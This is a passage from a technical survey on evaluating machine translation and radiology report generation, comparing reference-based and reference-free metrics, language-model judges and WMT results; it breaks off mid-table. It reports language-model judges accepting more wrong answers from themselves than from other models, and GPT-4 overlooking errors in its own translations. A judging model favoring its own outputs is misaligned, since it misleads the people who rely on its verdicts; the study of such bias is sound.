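### Radiology evaluators on ReXVal

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, tested their own evaluator and several others against the radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors. These are the sizes of Kendall's τ, separately for the candidates found with each measure:

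| Evaluator | CheXbert | BERTScore | RadGraph | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| RadGraph | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| CRIMSON, weighted error count | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GREEN and CRIMSON use language models to find and classify errors, and they clearly beat BLEU. The table doesn't show which of the two is better, because each column has only 50 reports and the 95% intervals overlap. On the CheXbert candidates, the interval is 0.46 to 0.75 for GREEN and 0.54 to 0.79 for CRIMSON.

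CRIMSON's error count beats its final score in every column. This may be partly because the gold score is an error count, while the final score also gives credit for correct findings.

Yu and colleagues used the ReXVal annotations to build RadCliQ, which combines BLEU, BERTScore and the two radiology measures. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes it as the measure closest to radiologists' judgment. Yet in two columns of Baharoon and colleagues' results, it does worse than its four closest equivalents among the separate measures. The two groups may have computed or transformed it differently, so this table isn't enough to conclude that RadCliQ is a bad measure.

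An error count can also correlate with the experts' count without matching it. *From Revisions to Insights* reports that GPT-4 found significantly more discrepancies than the radiologists in ReXVal, though the two counts had a correlation of 0.588. The extra discrepancies could be false alarms, or differences the radiologists didn't think worth counting.

CRIMSON has some protection against differences in reporting style. It ignores normal findings, because radiologists vary in how many they mention. It gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it has little effect, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. If the result isn't negative, and the original report has at least one finding with a weight above 0, the score is

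score = (credit for matched findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

A matched finding earns its full weight unless a detail such as the location is wrong. Suppose the original report lists an urgent finding with a weight of 1 and a nodule with a weight of 0.5. A candidate report mentions the urgent finding, misses the nodule, and adds an area of consolidation, also with a weight of 0.5. It scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33. If the consolidation is real and the original radiologist missed it, a corrected reference would contain all three findings, and the same candidate would score 1.5/2, or 0.75. Ignoring differences in style doesn't correct for an omission in the original report.

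### Evaluators that work with or without a reference

Some evaluators, such as xCOMET and MetricX-25, can score an output from the source alone or from the source and a reference. Each is a single model trained on both kinds of input, so it learns to use a reference when there is one and to score without one otherwise.

A hybrid model makes it easier to measure what a reference contributes, because a researcher can score the same outputs with the same model, once with the reference and once without it. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-22 are separately trained models, so a difference between their results might have nothing to do with the reference. However, a hybrid may have been trained more in one mode than in the other, so the comparison applies to that model and not to references in general.

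Training on MQM scores may also teach a hybrid to ignore harmless differences from the reference, such as "draft" for "draught". If the training data contain few false references, the hybrid has less chance to learn how to handle them.

T5Score shows how similar the two kinds of judging can be. Qin and colleagues start with a language model and compute the average log-probability of one text given another:

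score = (1/|a|) log p(a | b)

Here |a| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in text a. Text a is the output, and text b is the source for reference-free judging or the reference for reference-based judging. The final score averages the score of the output given the other text and the score of the other text given the output. Comparing the output with the source requires translation, while comparing it with the reference only requires recognizing a paraphrase.

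REFeREE, the text simplification evaluator from Huang and Kochmar, uses references only in training. It first learns to predict automatic measures that don't need a reference, such as similarity to the source. Then, on 1,536 pairs of a source and a reference simplification, it also learns to predict BLEU, BERTScore and SARI, a measure designed for simplification. Finally, it learns from human ratings.

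The evaluator sees only the source and the output at test time. It did better than LENS, which needs references, on overall human ratings, but mostly did worse on two smaller data sets with separate ratings for qualities such as fluency. So references can be useful in building an evaluator even if its users have none.

### Giving a language model the right answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a language model can judge answers it couldn't have given itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench with corrected references. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three experts marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, or said they weren't sure. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

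Five of the models then served as judges. In one task they saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to choose the correct one. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone gives 50% agreement, a κ of 0.30 means 65% agreement and a κ of 0.83 means about 92%. The results depended heavily on whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

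| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers fairly well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the others. This is the *Kater* problem in a different task. A human reference nearly closed the gap. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its judgments improved with a human reference but got worse when it wrote down its own answer first.

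The judges also favored their own outputs, a bias that Deutsch and colleagues describe. On average, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models. The difference was particularly large when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and a human reference reduced it.

These results probably overstate the benefit of human references a little, because the experts could see the same references when they marked the responses. The researchers also tested GPT-4o references that experts had confirmed as correct. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, average agreement over the five judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with the confirmed GPT-4o references and 0.46 with none. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the reference being correct, not from a person having written it.

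Current models can answer many more of these questions than the older judges in this experiment could, so they should need a reference less often. They will still need one for questions at the limit of their ability, which are the questions developers most want to use to compare new systems.

References don't reduce all mistakes equally. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares language models with human markers on physics answers written by GPT-3.5. Showing the judges the correct solution removed 85% of the cases in which they gave too much credit. But cases of too little credit rose slightly, from 9 to 12, possibly because the judges followed the solution too closely and rejected valid answers in a different form.

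A reference has a similar benefit when the evaluator judges weak mathematical proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme scored poor proofs an average of 1.7 points too high on a scale from 0 to 7. The improvement may not come entirely from the reference solution, because a marking scheme also states how much each step is worth.

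### Giving it a wrong answer

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references to look similar but reach a wrong result. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. With a reference taken from an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50. Judges apparently ignore irrelevant references but reject correct answers when the reference contains a plausible mistake.

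Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, looked at the opposite failure, in which the judge doesn't follow the reference. They replaced reference answers with false ones and told the judges to grade against the reference provided. If the question is about a goalkeeper and the reference now names someone who never played football, an answer with that person's name counts as correct. Each judge graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, with false references drawn at random from answers of the same type:

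| Judge | Original references | False references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Llama scored lower, so it must sometimes have accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, and failed mainly when the reference conflicted with their own answers.

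Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, and they found that larger models weren't reliably better. But GPT-5 hardly had the problem, and reasoning reduced it a lot in Qwen3, so the limitation seems more specific to particular models.

Whether an evaluator should follow a false reference depends on how the human annotations define an error. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges notice that a reference was wrong and grade the response correctly anyway, which raised their agreement with the experts. Lee and colleagues would count the same verdict as a failure, because in their data "correct" means "matches the reference". Krumdick and colleagues' standard suits an evaluator validated against MQM, where the experts judge from the source. For ReXVal, where the original report defines what counts as an error, an evaluator has to follow the reference even when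 it is wrong.

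## Comparing evaluators with and without references

It is hard to tell from WMT's results whether a reference brings an evaluator closer to the experts, because most evaluators that use references also differ from reference-free ones in other ways. If chrF beats GPT-4.1 on single segments, the reason may be the reference, but it may also be the languages, the measure of agreement, or how often each evaluator gives two translations the same score.

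### How to make the comparison fair

The basic design is to run one model twice on the same translations, with an input that is identical except for the reference. Then

gain = agreement with the reference − agreement without it

Both runs have to cover the same segments and systems. If the model fails to score a translation in one run, the researcher should drop that translation from both.

A control run in which neither version gets a reference is also useful. The gain should then be about zero, and if it isn't, the two versions differ in some other way. A second control supplies a reference that belongs to a different segment, as Krumdick and colleagues did with unrelated questions. This shows whether extra text in the prompt is enough to change the judgments.

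WMT has people judge human translations alongside the machine translations. If one of these human translations also serves as the reference, an overlap formula compares it with itself and gives it a perfect score. With 19 systems, counting the reference, 18 of the 171 pairs include the reference. If human judges rank the reference first, the formula gets all 18 right because of that automatic perfect score. If they rank it 11th, the formula gets ten of them wrong. The difference is 10/171, or 0.058 in pairwise accuracy, which is as large as many of the differences between evaluators. The simplest solution is to leave the reference out of the ranking in both runs.

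A second, independent human translation lets researchers score each human translation against the other and see how much the gain from using a reference depends on one translator's choices. Giving the evaluator both references at once should reduce the penalty for legitimate paraphrases, but most users have only one reference, so they also need the single-reference result.

Finally, the gain from using a reference probably depends on how good the reference is. If people have judged the reference translation, each of its segments has a gold score. Researchers can then group the segments of one language pair by whether their references are good or bad, and calculate the gain for each group. Comparing language pairs is easier, but it mixes the effect of reference quality with other differences between the languages.

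### From 2021 to 2024

Trained evaluators dominated WMT's results in these years, and the advantage of having a reference shrank. Reference-free versions of COMET were already competitive in 2021. But in 2022 the leading evaluators, including MetricX and COMET-22, all used references, and COMETKiwi-22, one of the best reference-free evaluators, was clearly behind.

By 2023, evaluators without references performed almost as well as those with them. xCOMET and MetricX-23 each had a version with a reference and one without, and the reference-free versions scored less than 0.02 lower on the overall measure. GEMBA-MQM, which prompted GPT-4 without a reference, scored about the same as MetricX-23. The organizers titled their report *Metrics Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* because poor references had become a problem for the evaluators that relied on them. In 2024, MetricX was again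 only slightly better with a reference.

### The surprise of 2025

WMT's 2025 results broke this pattern. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references, with tie-calibrated accuracy for segments and SPA for systems:

| Evaluator | Reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
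| TASER | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| TASER | no | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.484 | 0.526 |

The title of the report by Lavie and colleagues includes the phrase "References Still Help". At the segment level, YiSi-1 and chrF outperformed every trained or prompted evaluator, and the ten best evaluators all used a reference. At the system level, GPT-4.1 without a reference had the highest score, but TASER with a reference shared first rank with it.

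The table supports that title less well than it seems to, because YiSi-1 and GPT-4.1 have almost nothing in common and the gap between them doesn't show how much a reference helps. TASER and MetricX-25 each appear with and without a reference, so they allow a more direct comparison.

### The two matched pairs

Each of them uses the same underlying model in both versions. The last row for each evaluator leaves out the translation systems that developers might have tuned on automatic evaluators:

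| Evaluator | Level | With reference | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | segment | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.050 |
| TASER | system | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.013 |
| TASER | system, without tuned systems | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.004 |
| MetricX-25 | segment | 0.539 | 0.524 | 0.015 |
| MetricX-25 | system | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.046 |
| MetricX-25 | system, without tuned systems | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.002 |

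All six gains are positive, but the system-level gains nearly disappear when the tuned systems are excluded. For MetricX-25, this is probably because some developers use reference-free evaluators to select their system's output, which leads to translations that such evaluators overrate. A reference partly protects the evaluator against this. MetricX-25 ranked systems that were not tuned this way about equally well with and without a reference.

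TASER's gain at the segment level is the largest in the table, but there is a problem with it. WMT provided no references for English–Italian and English–Maasai, and the TASER team submitted scores from both versions anyway. This amounts to a control run, and the "with reference" version still did better:

| Level | TASER's gain, 14 pairs with references | TASER's gain, 2 pairs without references |
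|---|---|---|
| Segment | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| System | 0.013 | 0.028 |

So the two versions must differ in something other than the reference, perhaps the wording of the prompt or random variation between runs. Subtracting the control leaves a gain of 0.015 for segments and a loss of 0.015 for systems. This correction is rough, because it relies on only two very different language pairs. Even so, the reference should not get credit for the whole 0.050. The corrected segment-level gain happens to equal MetricX-25's.

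COMET-22 had a much larger lead over COMETKiwi-22, 0.055 for segments and 0.183 for systems. This comparison is weaker because the two models were trained separately, but the lead is large enough to suggest that the older trained evaluators relied heavily on the reference.

### Finding terrible translations

An average can hide a large benefit on a few translations. Lavie and colleagues also tested how well evaluators find catastrophic translations, meaning those with an ESA score below 10. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task asked for Cyrillic. For each evaluator, the researchers chose the score threshold that gave the highest F1. These are the results in percent:

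| English into | TASER with reference | TASER without | MetricX-25 with reference | MetricX-25 without | GPT-4.1 (no reference) | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 56 | 23 | 51 | 51 | 74 | 86 |
| Bhojpuri | 50 | 36 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 78 |
| Icelandic | 53 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| Estonian | 21 | 9 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| Russian | 16 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77 | 76 | 79 | 77 | 84 | 98 |

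TASER did better with a reference in all six languages, and improved by far the most in Serbian. That makes sense, because a Cyrillic reference makes it obvious when a translation uses the wrong alphabet. But GPT-4.1 found most of the catastrophic Serbian translations without a reference. MetricX-25 hardly benefited from having one.

The high Arabic figures are weak evidence of evaluator quality. An evaluator that saw only the source scored 76% on Arabic, because most of the translations were catastrophic and labelling all of them catastrophic already gives a high F1.

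### Why did chrF do so well?

Besides the difficult source texts and the longer but fewer segments, Lavie and colleagues mention that there were more language pairs than before and that translation quality varied more. They did not test these possible reasons separately, and replacing SPA with pairwise accuracy didn't explain the results either.

Their analysis of tuned systems explains part of the result. At the system level, chrF led COMET-22 by 0.080 with all systems included, but by only 0.016 without those that developers might have tuned. Tuning therefore accounts for most of COMET-22's deficit in ranking systems. They ran no equivalent test for single segments, where chrF's success was more surprising.

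The low segment-level scores of the prompted models may be due more to ties than to references. One of WMT's baselines predicts quality from the source alone, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It got 0.193, which means the human scores were tied in about 19% of pairs. An evaluator that never gave ties and ordered every pair at random would get about (1 − 0.193)/2, or 0.40. Eleven of the twelve general-purpose models scored below that. Claude 4 got 0.352, although its system-level score of 0.833 put it in the second rank group.

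Claude 4's worse-than-chance result probably arises because prompted models choose from a few round numbers and so give many translations the same score. Perrella and colleagues showed that tie calibration can add ties but can't remove them, which puts such evaluators at a disadvantage when human ties are rare. Breaking the models' ties at random would show how much of the gap comes from this.

Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.176 is even stranger, because an evaluator that calls every pair a tie would score the share of pairs that humans tied. Missing or unreadable replies might explain it.

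Ties can't explain why chrF also beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25, which almost never give two translations the same score. The choice of languages probably matters here. chrF compares characters and needs no training data in Bhojpuri or Icelandic, whereas a trained evaluator may have been trained on few or no rated examples in these languages. Lavie and colleagues note that trained evaluators do worse in domains outside their training data and tend to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages.

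Length is another possible explanation, because until 2024 the segments in WMT's data were mostly single sentences. One 2025 submission, SEGALE-QE, extended MetricX to long texts by splitting paragraphs into sentences, matching them with the source, and averaging the sentence scores. It got 0.509 at the segment level, compared with 0.524 for MetricX-25 without a reference. The two systems differ in other ways, but if length were the main problem, splitting would probably have helped more.

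WMT's use of chrF to choose which sources people judged may also have helped chrF, because it removed segments on which chrF would have given all translations nearly the same score. But the selection could also have hurt chrF, because translations often differ in wording through legitimate paraphrase, which chrF penalizes. Researchers could settle the question by applying the same selection to older data in which people had judged every source.

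WMT also used automatic evaluators to decide which systems people would judge. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the automatic results may favor systems that use automatic evaluators to choose among candidate translations. If so, the test contained unusually many outputs that modern evaluators overrate. It also contained the translations into the wrong language or script, which the automatic filter had failed to remove. Evaluators similar to those in the filter were therefore tested on more of the outputs they misjudge, while chrF probably misjudges fewer of them. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the gains that COMET-like evaluators made when the tuned systems were left out.

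### Strong and weak references

If chrF owed its success to the references, it should do worse where the references are bad. Lavie and colleagues tested this by sorting language pairs according to how well the reference itself did in the human evaluation. In the strong group, the reference was alone in first place. This group consists of English into Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and a fifth pair that they give as Japanese–English, although the test included only Japanese–Chinese. In the weak group, the reference was in the middle of the ranking:

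| Language pair | Rank of the reference |
|---|---|
| English–Russian | 9–11 of 19 |
| English–Chinese | 11–13 of 19 |
| Czech–German | 9–12 of 21 |

They then calculated how much each evaluator's system-level agreement changed from the strong group to the weak one:

| Evaluator | Reference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
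| spBLEU | yes | −0.143 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | no | +0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

(spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words.)

The five overlap and embedding evaluators lost far more than any others. The ten evaluators with the largest gains were all reference-free, as Lavie and colleagues say they expected.

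A reference-free evaluator isn't given the reference, so a bad reference can't explain why its judgments improved. The gains must come from other differences between the groups, the most obvious being language. Most of the models with the largest gains are small, and they presumably handle Russian, Chinese and German much better than Estonian, Icelandic or Egyptian Arabic.

The same problem affects the losses. A human translation is more likely to rank first in a language where machine translation is still poor, and there the systems probably also differ more in quality, which makes them easier to rank. In Czech–German, where many systems beat the human translator, they may be so close in quality that word-overlap metrics would rank them poorly even with a perfect reference.

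GPT-4.1 is a rough control because it is reference-free and handles all these languages fairly well. Its agreement fell by 0.030, so perhaps 0.030 of chrF's 0.152 drop is unrelated to the reference. The remaining 0.12 would still be a large effect. A small model would be a useless control here, because subtracting Llama 3.1 8B's gain in agreement would more than double the estimated harm.

TASER and MetricX-25 with references are a more informative comparison. Neither is among the ten evaluators with the largest losses, so each lost at most 0.030, even though they were given the same weak references as chrF. This suggests that a mediocre reference does little harm to an evaluator that also uses the source, and mainly harms those that only measure similarity to the reference.

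### References made with machines

For 2026, WMT replaced references translated from scratch with corrected or automatically generated ones. It labels each reference in the test data "human", "postedit" or "pseudo", with one type per language pair, although its task description lists only the last two. Czech–Ukrainian has no references, and WMT planned to analyze it separately.

Kanojia and colleagues describe how they built pseudo-references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no reference that a person had written or corrected. The procedure had four steps:

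1. Seven translation models, some with several different prompts, produced up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents.
2. Three reference-free evaluators (MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL) scored every candidate.
3. A program chose one candidate per document.
4. GPT-5.5 rewrote the choice in a few cases where it seemed especially weak. In the final set this affected only 29 documents.

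The first selection method combined the rankings of MetricX and CometKiwi. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, because the program confuses Indonesian with Malay, but most of the others were real errors. Of the 198 Kazakh references, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 Belarusian references, 50 were in Ukrainian. The evaluators had ranked fluent text in a neighboring language above a correct translation.

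The researchers solved this with a penalty:

adjusted score = z − 3p

Here z is the candidate's MetricX score relative to the other candidates for the same document, measured in standard deviations, with higher being better. If the language identifier classifies the text as being in the wrong language, p is its confidence, from 0 to 1. Otherwise p is 0. No wrong-language documents remained, and the average predicted quality was slightly better than with the first method.

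They relied mainly on MetricX because it had agreed best with the human scores from 2025. But its agreement was still weak. It scored the better of two translations higher only 58.3% of the time, and the other two evaluators were even closer to the 50% expected by chance.

In the later human evaluation, the reference was within two ESA points of the best competing systems when the program had chosen a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 14 to 17 points worse when it had chosen one from an open model specialized in translation. A better candidate was probably available for many of these documents, but the evaluators failed to identify it.

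### The circularity

Pseudo-references bring the biases of reference-free evaluators into reference-based evaluation. The process works like this:

1. A reference-free evaluator wrongly prefers a certain kind of translation.
2. The selection turns translations of this kind into references.
3. A reference-based evaluator gives high scores to systems whose output resembles the references.
4. The two evaluators then agree with each other, and the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

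If the reference for a Kazakh task were in Russian, chrF would give a high score to a system that also wrote Russian and a low score to one that correctly wrote Kazakh.

Systems that supplied the references also gain an advantage. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the references in Kanojia and colleagues' set. It had the highest chrF score against these references but ranked eighth in the human evaluation. This is a milder form of scoring a reference against itself. Kanojia and colleagues recorded where each reference came from, so others can recalculate the ranking without the segments whose references came from a competing system.

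The gold scores don't have this problem, because the annotators compare translations with the source. A validation against human error marks can therefore reveal the bias if it includes the systems that supplied the references.

Pseudo-references seem to do little overall damage to system rankings. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to rank 30 systems on the same 1,363 segments, once with their own pseudo-references and once with human translations made from scratch. Kendall's τ-b with the human ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human references. This is a much cleaner test of reference quality than the comparison of language pairs in 2025, because only the reference changes.

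But it covers only chrF and only language pairs with a human translation. The wrong-language references were mostly in Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, which have no human reference to compare with. Over all 16 pairs, τ-b with the human ranking was only 0.63, though that figure covers more systems, compared on different segments.

### WMT26

The 2026 results favor prompted models without a reference. These are the official figures for eight language pairs as *Hy-MT3* reprints them, together with Tencent's own evaluator, TransRubric. The measure for segments is pairwise difference correlation, so those figures aren't comparable with the ones from 2025:

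| Evaluator | Reference-free | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | yes | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | yes | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10, an ensemble | no | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | no | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | no | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | no | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | no | 0.540 | 0.822 |
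| COMETKiwi-22 | yes | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best and worst evaluators in this table are both reference-free. An old trained model like COMETKiwi-22 does badly without a reference, while a current language model seems to do well without one. The organizers' title, *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, listed in the conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, suggests that smaller open models can do well too.

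Several things changed between 2025 and 2026, including the language models, the segment-level measure, the annotation protocol, the languages and the way the references were made. Evaluators that stayed the same help separate the effects of these changes. At the system level, chrF was ahead of COMET-22 in both years. At the segment level, BERTScore nearly matched chrF in 2025 but was far behind it in 2026, with 0.496 against 0.601. Neither evaluator had changed, so changes in the test must have widened the gap. Better models alone therefore can't explain the rise of the prompted models.

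None of these evaluators appears both with and without a reference, so the results don't show whether Gemini 3.6 Flash would have done even better with one. Tencent tested TransRubric against WMT's human scores using Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge and no references. But when it used TransRubric to compare translation models on WMT's 2026 texts, it provided references and used two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. The good result in the table applies only to the first setup, so the second needs its own validation.

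## Testing whether a high correlation is misleading

An evaluator can agree closely with the gold scores without judging translations well. It may have learned a shortcut, or the test may contain few of the translations it gets wrong. Researchers can check for these problems in several ways, most of which reuse scores from the validation.

### Evaluators that lack information

The source-only evaluator that Perrella and colleagues used to test grouping is one of their "sentinel" evaluators, which lack information needed to judge a translation properly. Others are given only the output or only the reference. If a sentinel scores nearly as well as the real evaluators, the test measures something other than how well an evaluator compares a translation with its source.

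WMT included two sentinels in 2025. These are averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Evaluator | What it sees | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | source | 0.193 | 0.509 |
| Output-only sentinel | output | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | source, output | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4.1 | source, output | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| YiSi-1 | output, reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |

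The source-only sentinel does as badly as it should, because both measures compare translations of the same sources.

The output-only sentinel is more worrying. At the segment level it beat 25 of the 43 real evaluators, including GPT-4.1, although Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels rank low throughout. Frequent ties probably explain part of GPT-4.1's low score, but not that of COMETKiwi-22, which almost never gives tied scores and uses the source as well as the output. On the two language pairs without references, the sentinel was only 0.036 behind the best evaluator. At the system level the best evaluators were far ahead of it, so ranking systems well required more than reading the output.

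A strong output-only sentinel makes other evaluators' results look less impressive. GEMBA-v2's segment-level score of 0.533 is only 0.039 above what a model can score from the translation alone. This doesn't prove that the other evaluators ignore the source, because bad grammar is a real error and a clumsy translation is often also a wrong one.

The margin also depends on the measure of agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports 2024 results in which the output-only sentinel came sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy but 10th, 11th and 16th under three other segment-level measures.

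Researchers who don't want to train a sentinel can pair each output with the source of a different segment and run their own evaluator on these pairs. If agreement with the humans hardly falls, the evaluator wasn't using the source much.

### Systems tuned on an evaluator

Leaving out the translation systems that developers may have tuned on an evaluator shows how much those systems distort its results. For this test, Lavie and colleagues kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 was not the only evaluator whose system-level agreement changed:

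| Evaluator | All systems | Without systems likely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.11 |
| Polyic-3, a relative of COMET | 0.607 | 0.699 | +0.09 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.01 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.374 | −0.09 |

The output-only sentinel gained more than any other evaluator, although probably no one tuned a translation system on it. So an evaluator can overrate tuned systems even if their developers tuned on a different one. The sentinel shares its underlying language model, much of its training data, and presumably some of its preferences with the COMET family.

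Removing systems also changes the test in other ways. The correlation for Command R7B, a small model, fell by 0.09, and tuning is unlikely to explain the drop. Repeatedly removing the same number of randomly chosen systems would show how large a change to expect by chance.

UvA-MT's developers trained a Gemma 3 model and entered it as a translation system. They also used the same model as an evaluator, scoring each translation by the average likelihood the model assigned to its words. Favoring its own translations can't be the evaluator's main problem, because its agreement with human judgments fell further when the tuned systems, probably including its own, were removed. An SPA below 0.5 means that it tended to prefer the worse system, perhaps because good translations are often less predictable than mediocre ones.

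The evidence that GPT-4 favors its own translations is clearer. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) counted how often evaluators gave perfect scores to each system's translations, with and without human-marked errors. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4, was the best at finding error-free translations, but it often reported no errors in GPT-4's translations when the annotators had found some. MaTESe overrated many systems about equally, which distorts their ranking less.

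### What happens when an evaluator picks the translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether a higher score from an evaluator means a better translation. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 candidate translations for each source, and an evaluator chose one. Reference-free evaluators took the candidate with the highest score, while reference-based ones used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scored each candidate using the others as references. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word.

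Here is how four evaluators scored the chosen translations (lower is better for MetricX-23, higher for the others):

| Translation chosen by | MetricX-23 | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |

MetricX-23 and xCOMET-XXL each scored their own selections highest, but each also scored the other's selections above the baseline. A team that tuned on one metric and checked with the other would have reported clear progress.

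Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM annotations for 400 sources in each of six language pairs, with the same person judging all versions of a source. The annotators generally rated translations chosen by a single evaluator's scores no better than those from greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, they rated the translations selected with MetricX-23 significantly worse.

In one Chinese source text, a seller hasn't shipped an item yet and can do so in the afternoon. MetricX-23 and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The annotator gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, while xCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000. The greedy translation was a little awkward but had no accuracy errors.

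The same trade-off appears across all the Chinese user reviews. Compared with greedy decoding, selecting translations with MetricX-23 lowered the average fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation models had more room to improve in fluency, which would explain why earlier studies found that this kind of selection helped.

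It worked better to have several evaluators each rank the 128 candidates and then choose the candidate with the best average rank. One combination of evaluators significantly beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation. Different evaluators seem to make different mistakes, so they rarely all give a high rank to a candidate that one of them overrates. In the example about the seller, COMET-22 and CometKiwi-XXL both scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one.

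The study covers only one translation model, from 2023, and current systems and evaluators are much stronger. Still, validating an evaluator on untuned systems gives little evidence of how it will perform once developers start optimizing for its scores. Testing that requires data that include outputs the evaluator itself selected.

### Adequacy and fluency

MQM's penalties combine adequacy errors, where the translation doesn't convey the source's meaning, with fluency errors, where the text is ungrammatical or unnatural. An evaluator might be good at finding only one kind, and whether it ranks systems well would then depend on how the systems in the test differ.

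Suppose one test contains systems P, Q and R, and another contains S, T and U. These are invented mean penalties:

| System | Adequacy | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| R | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| S | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| T | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
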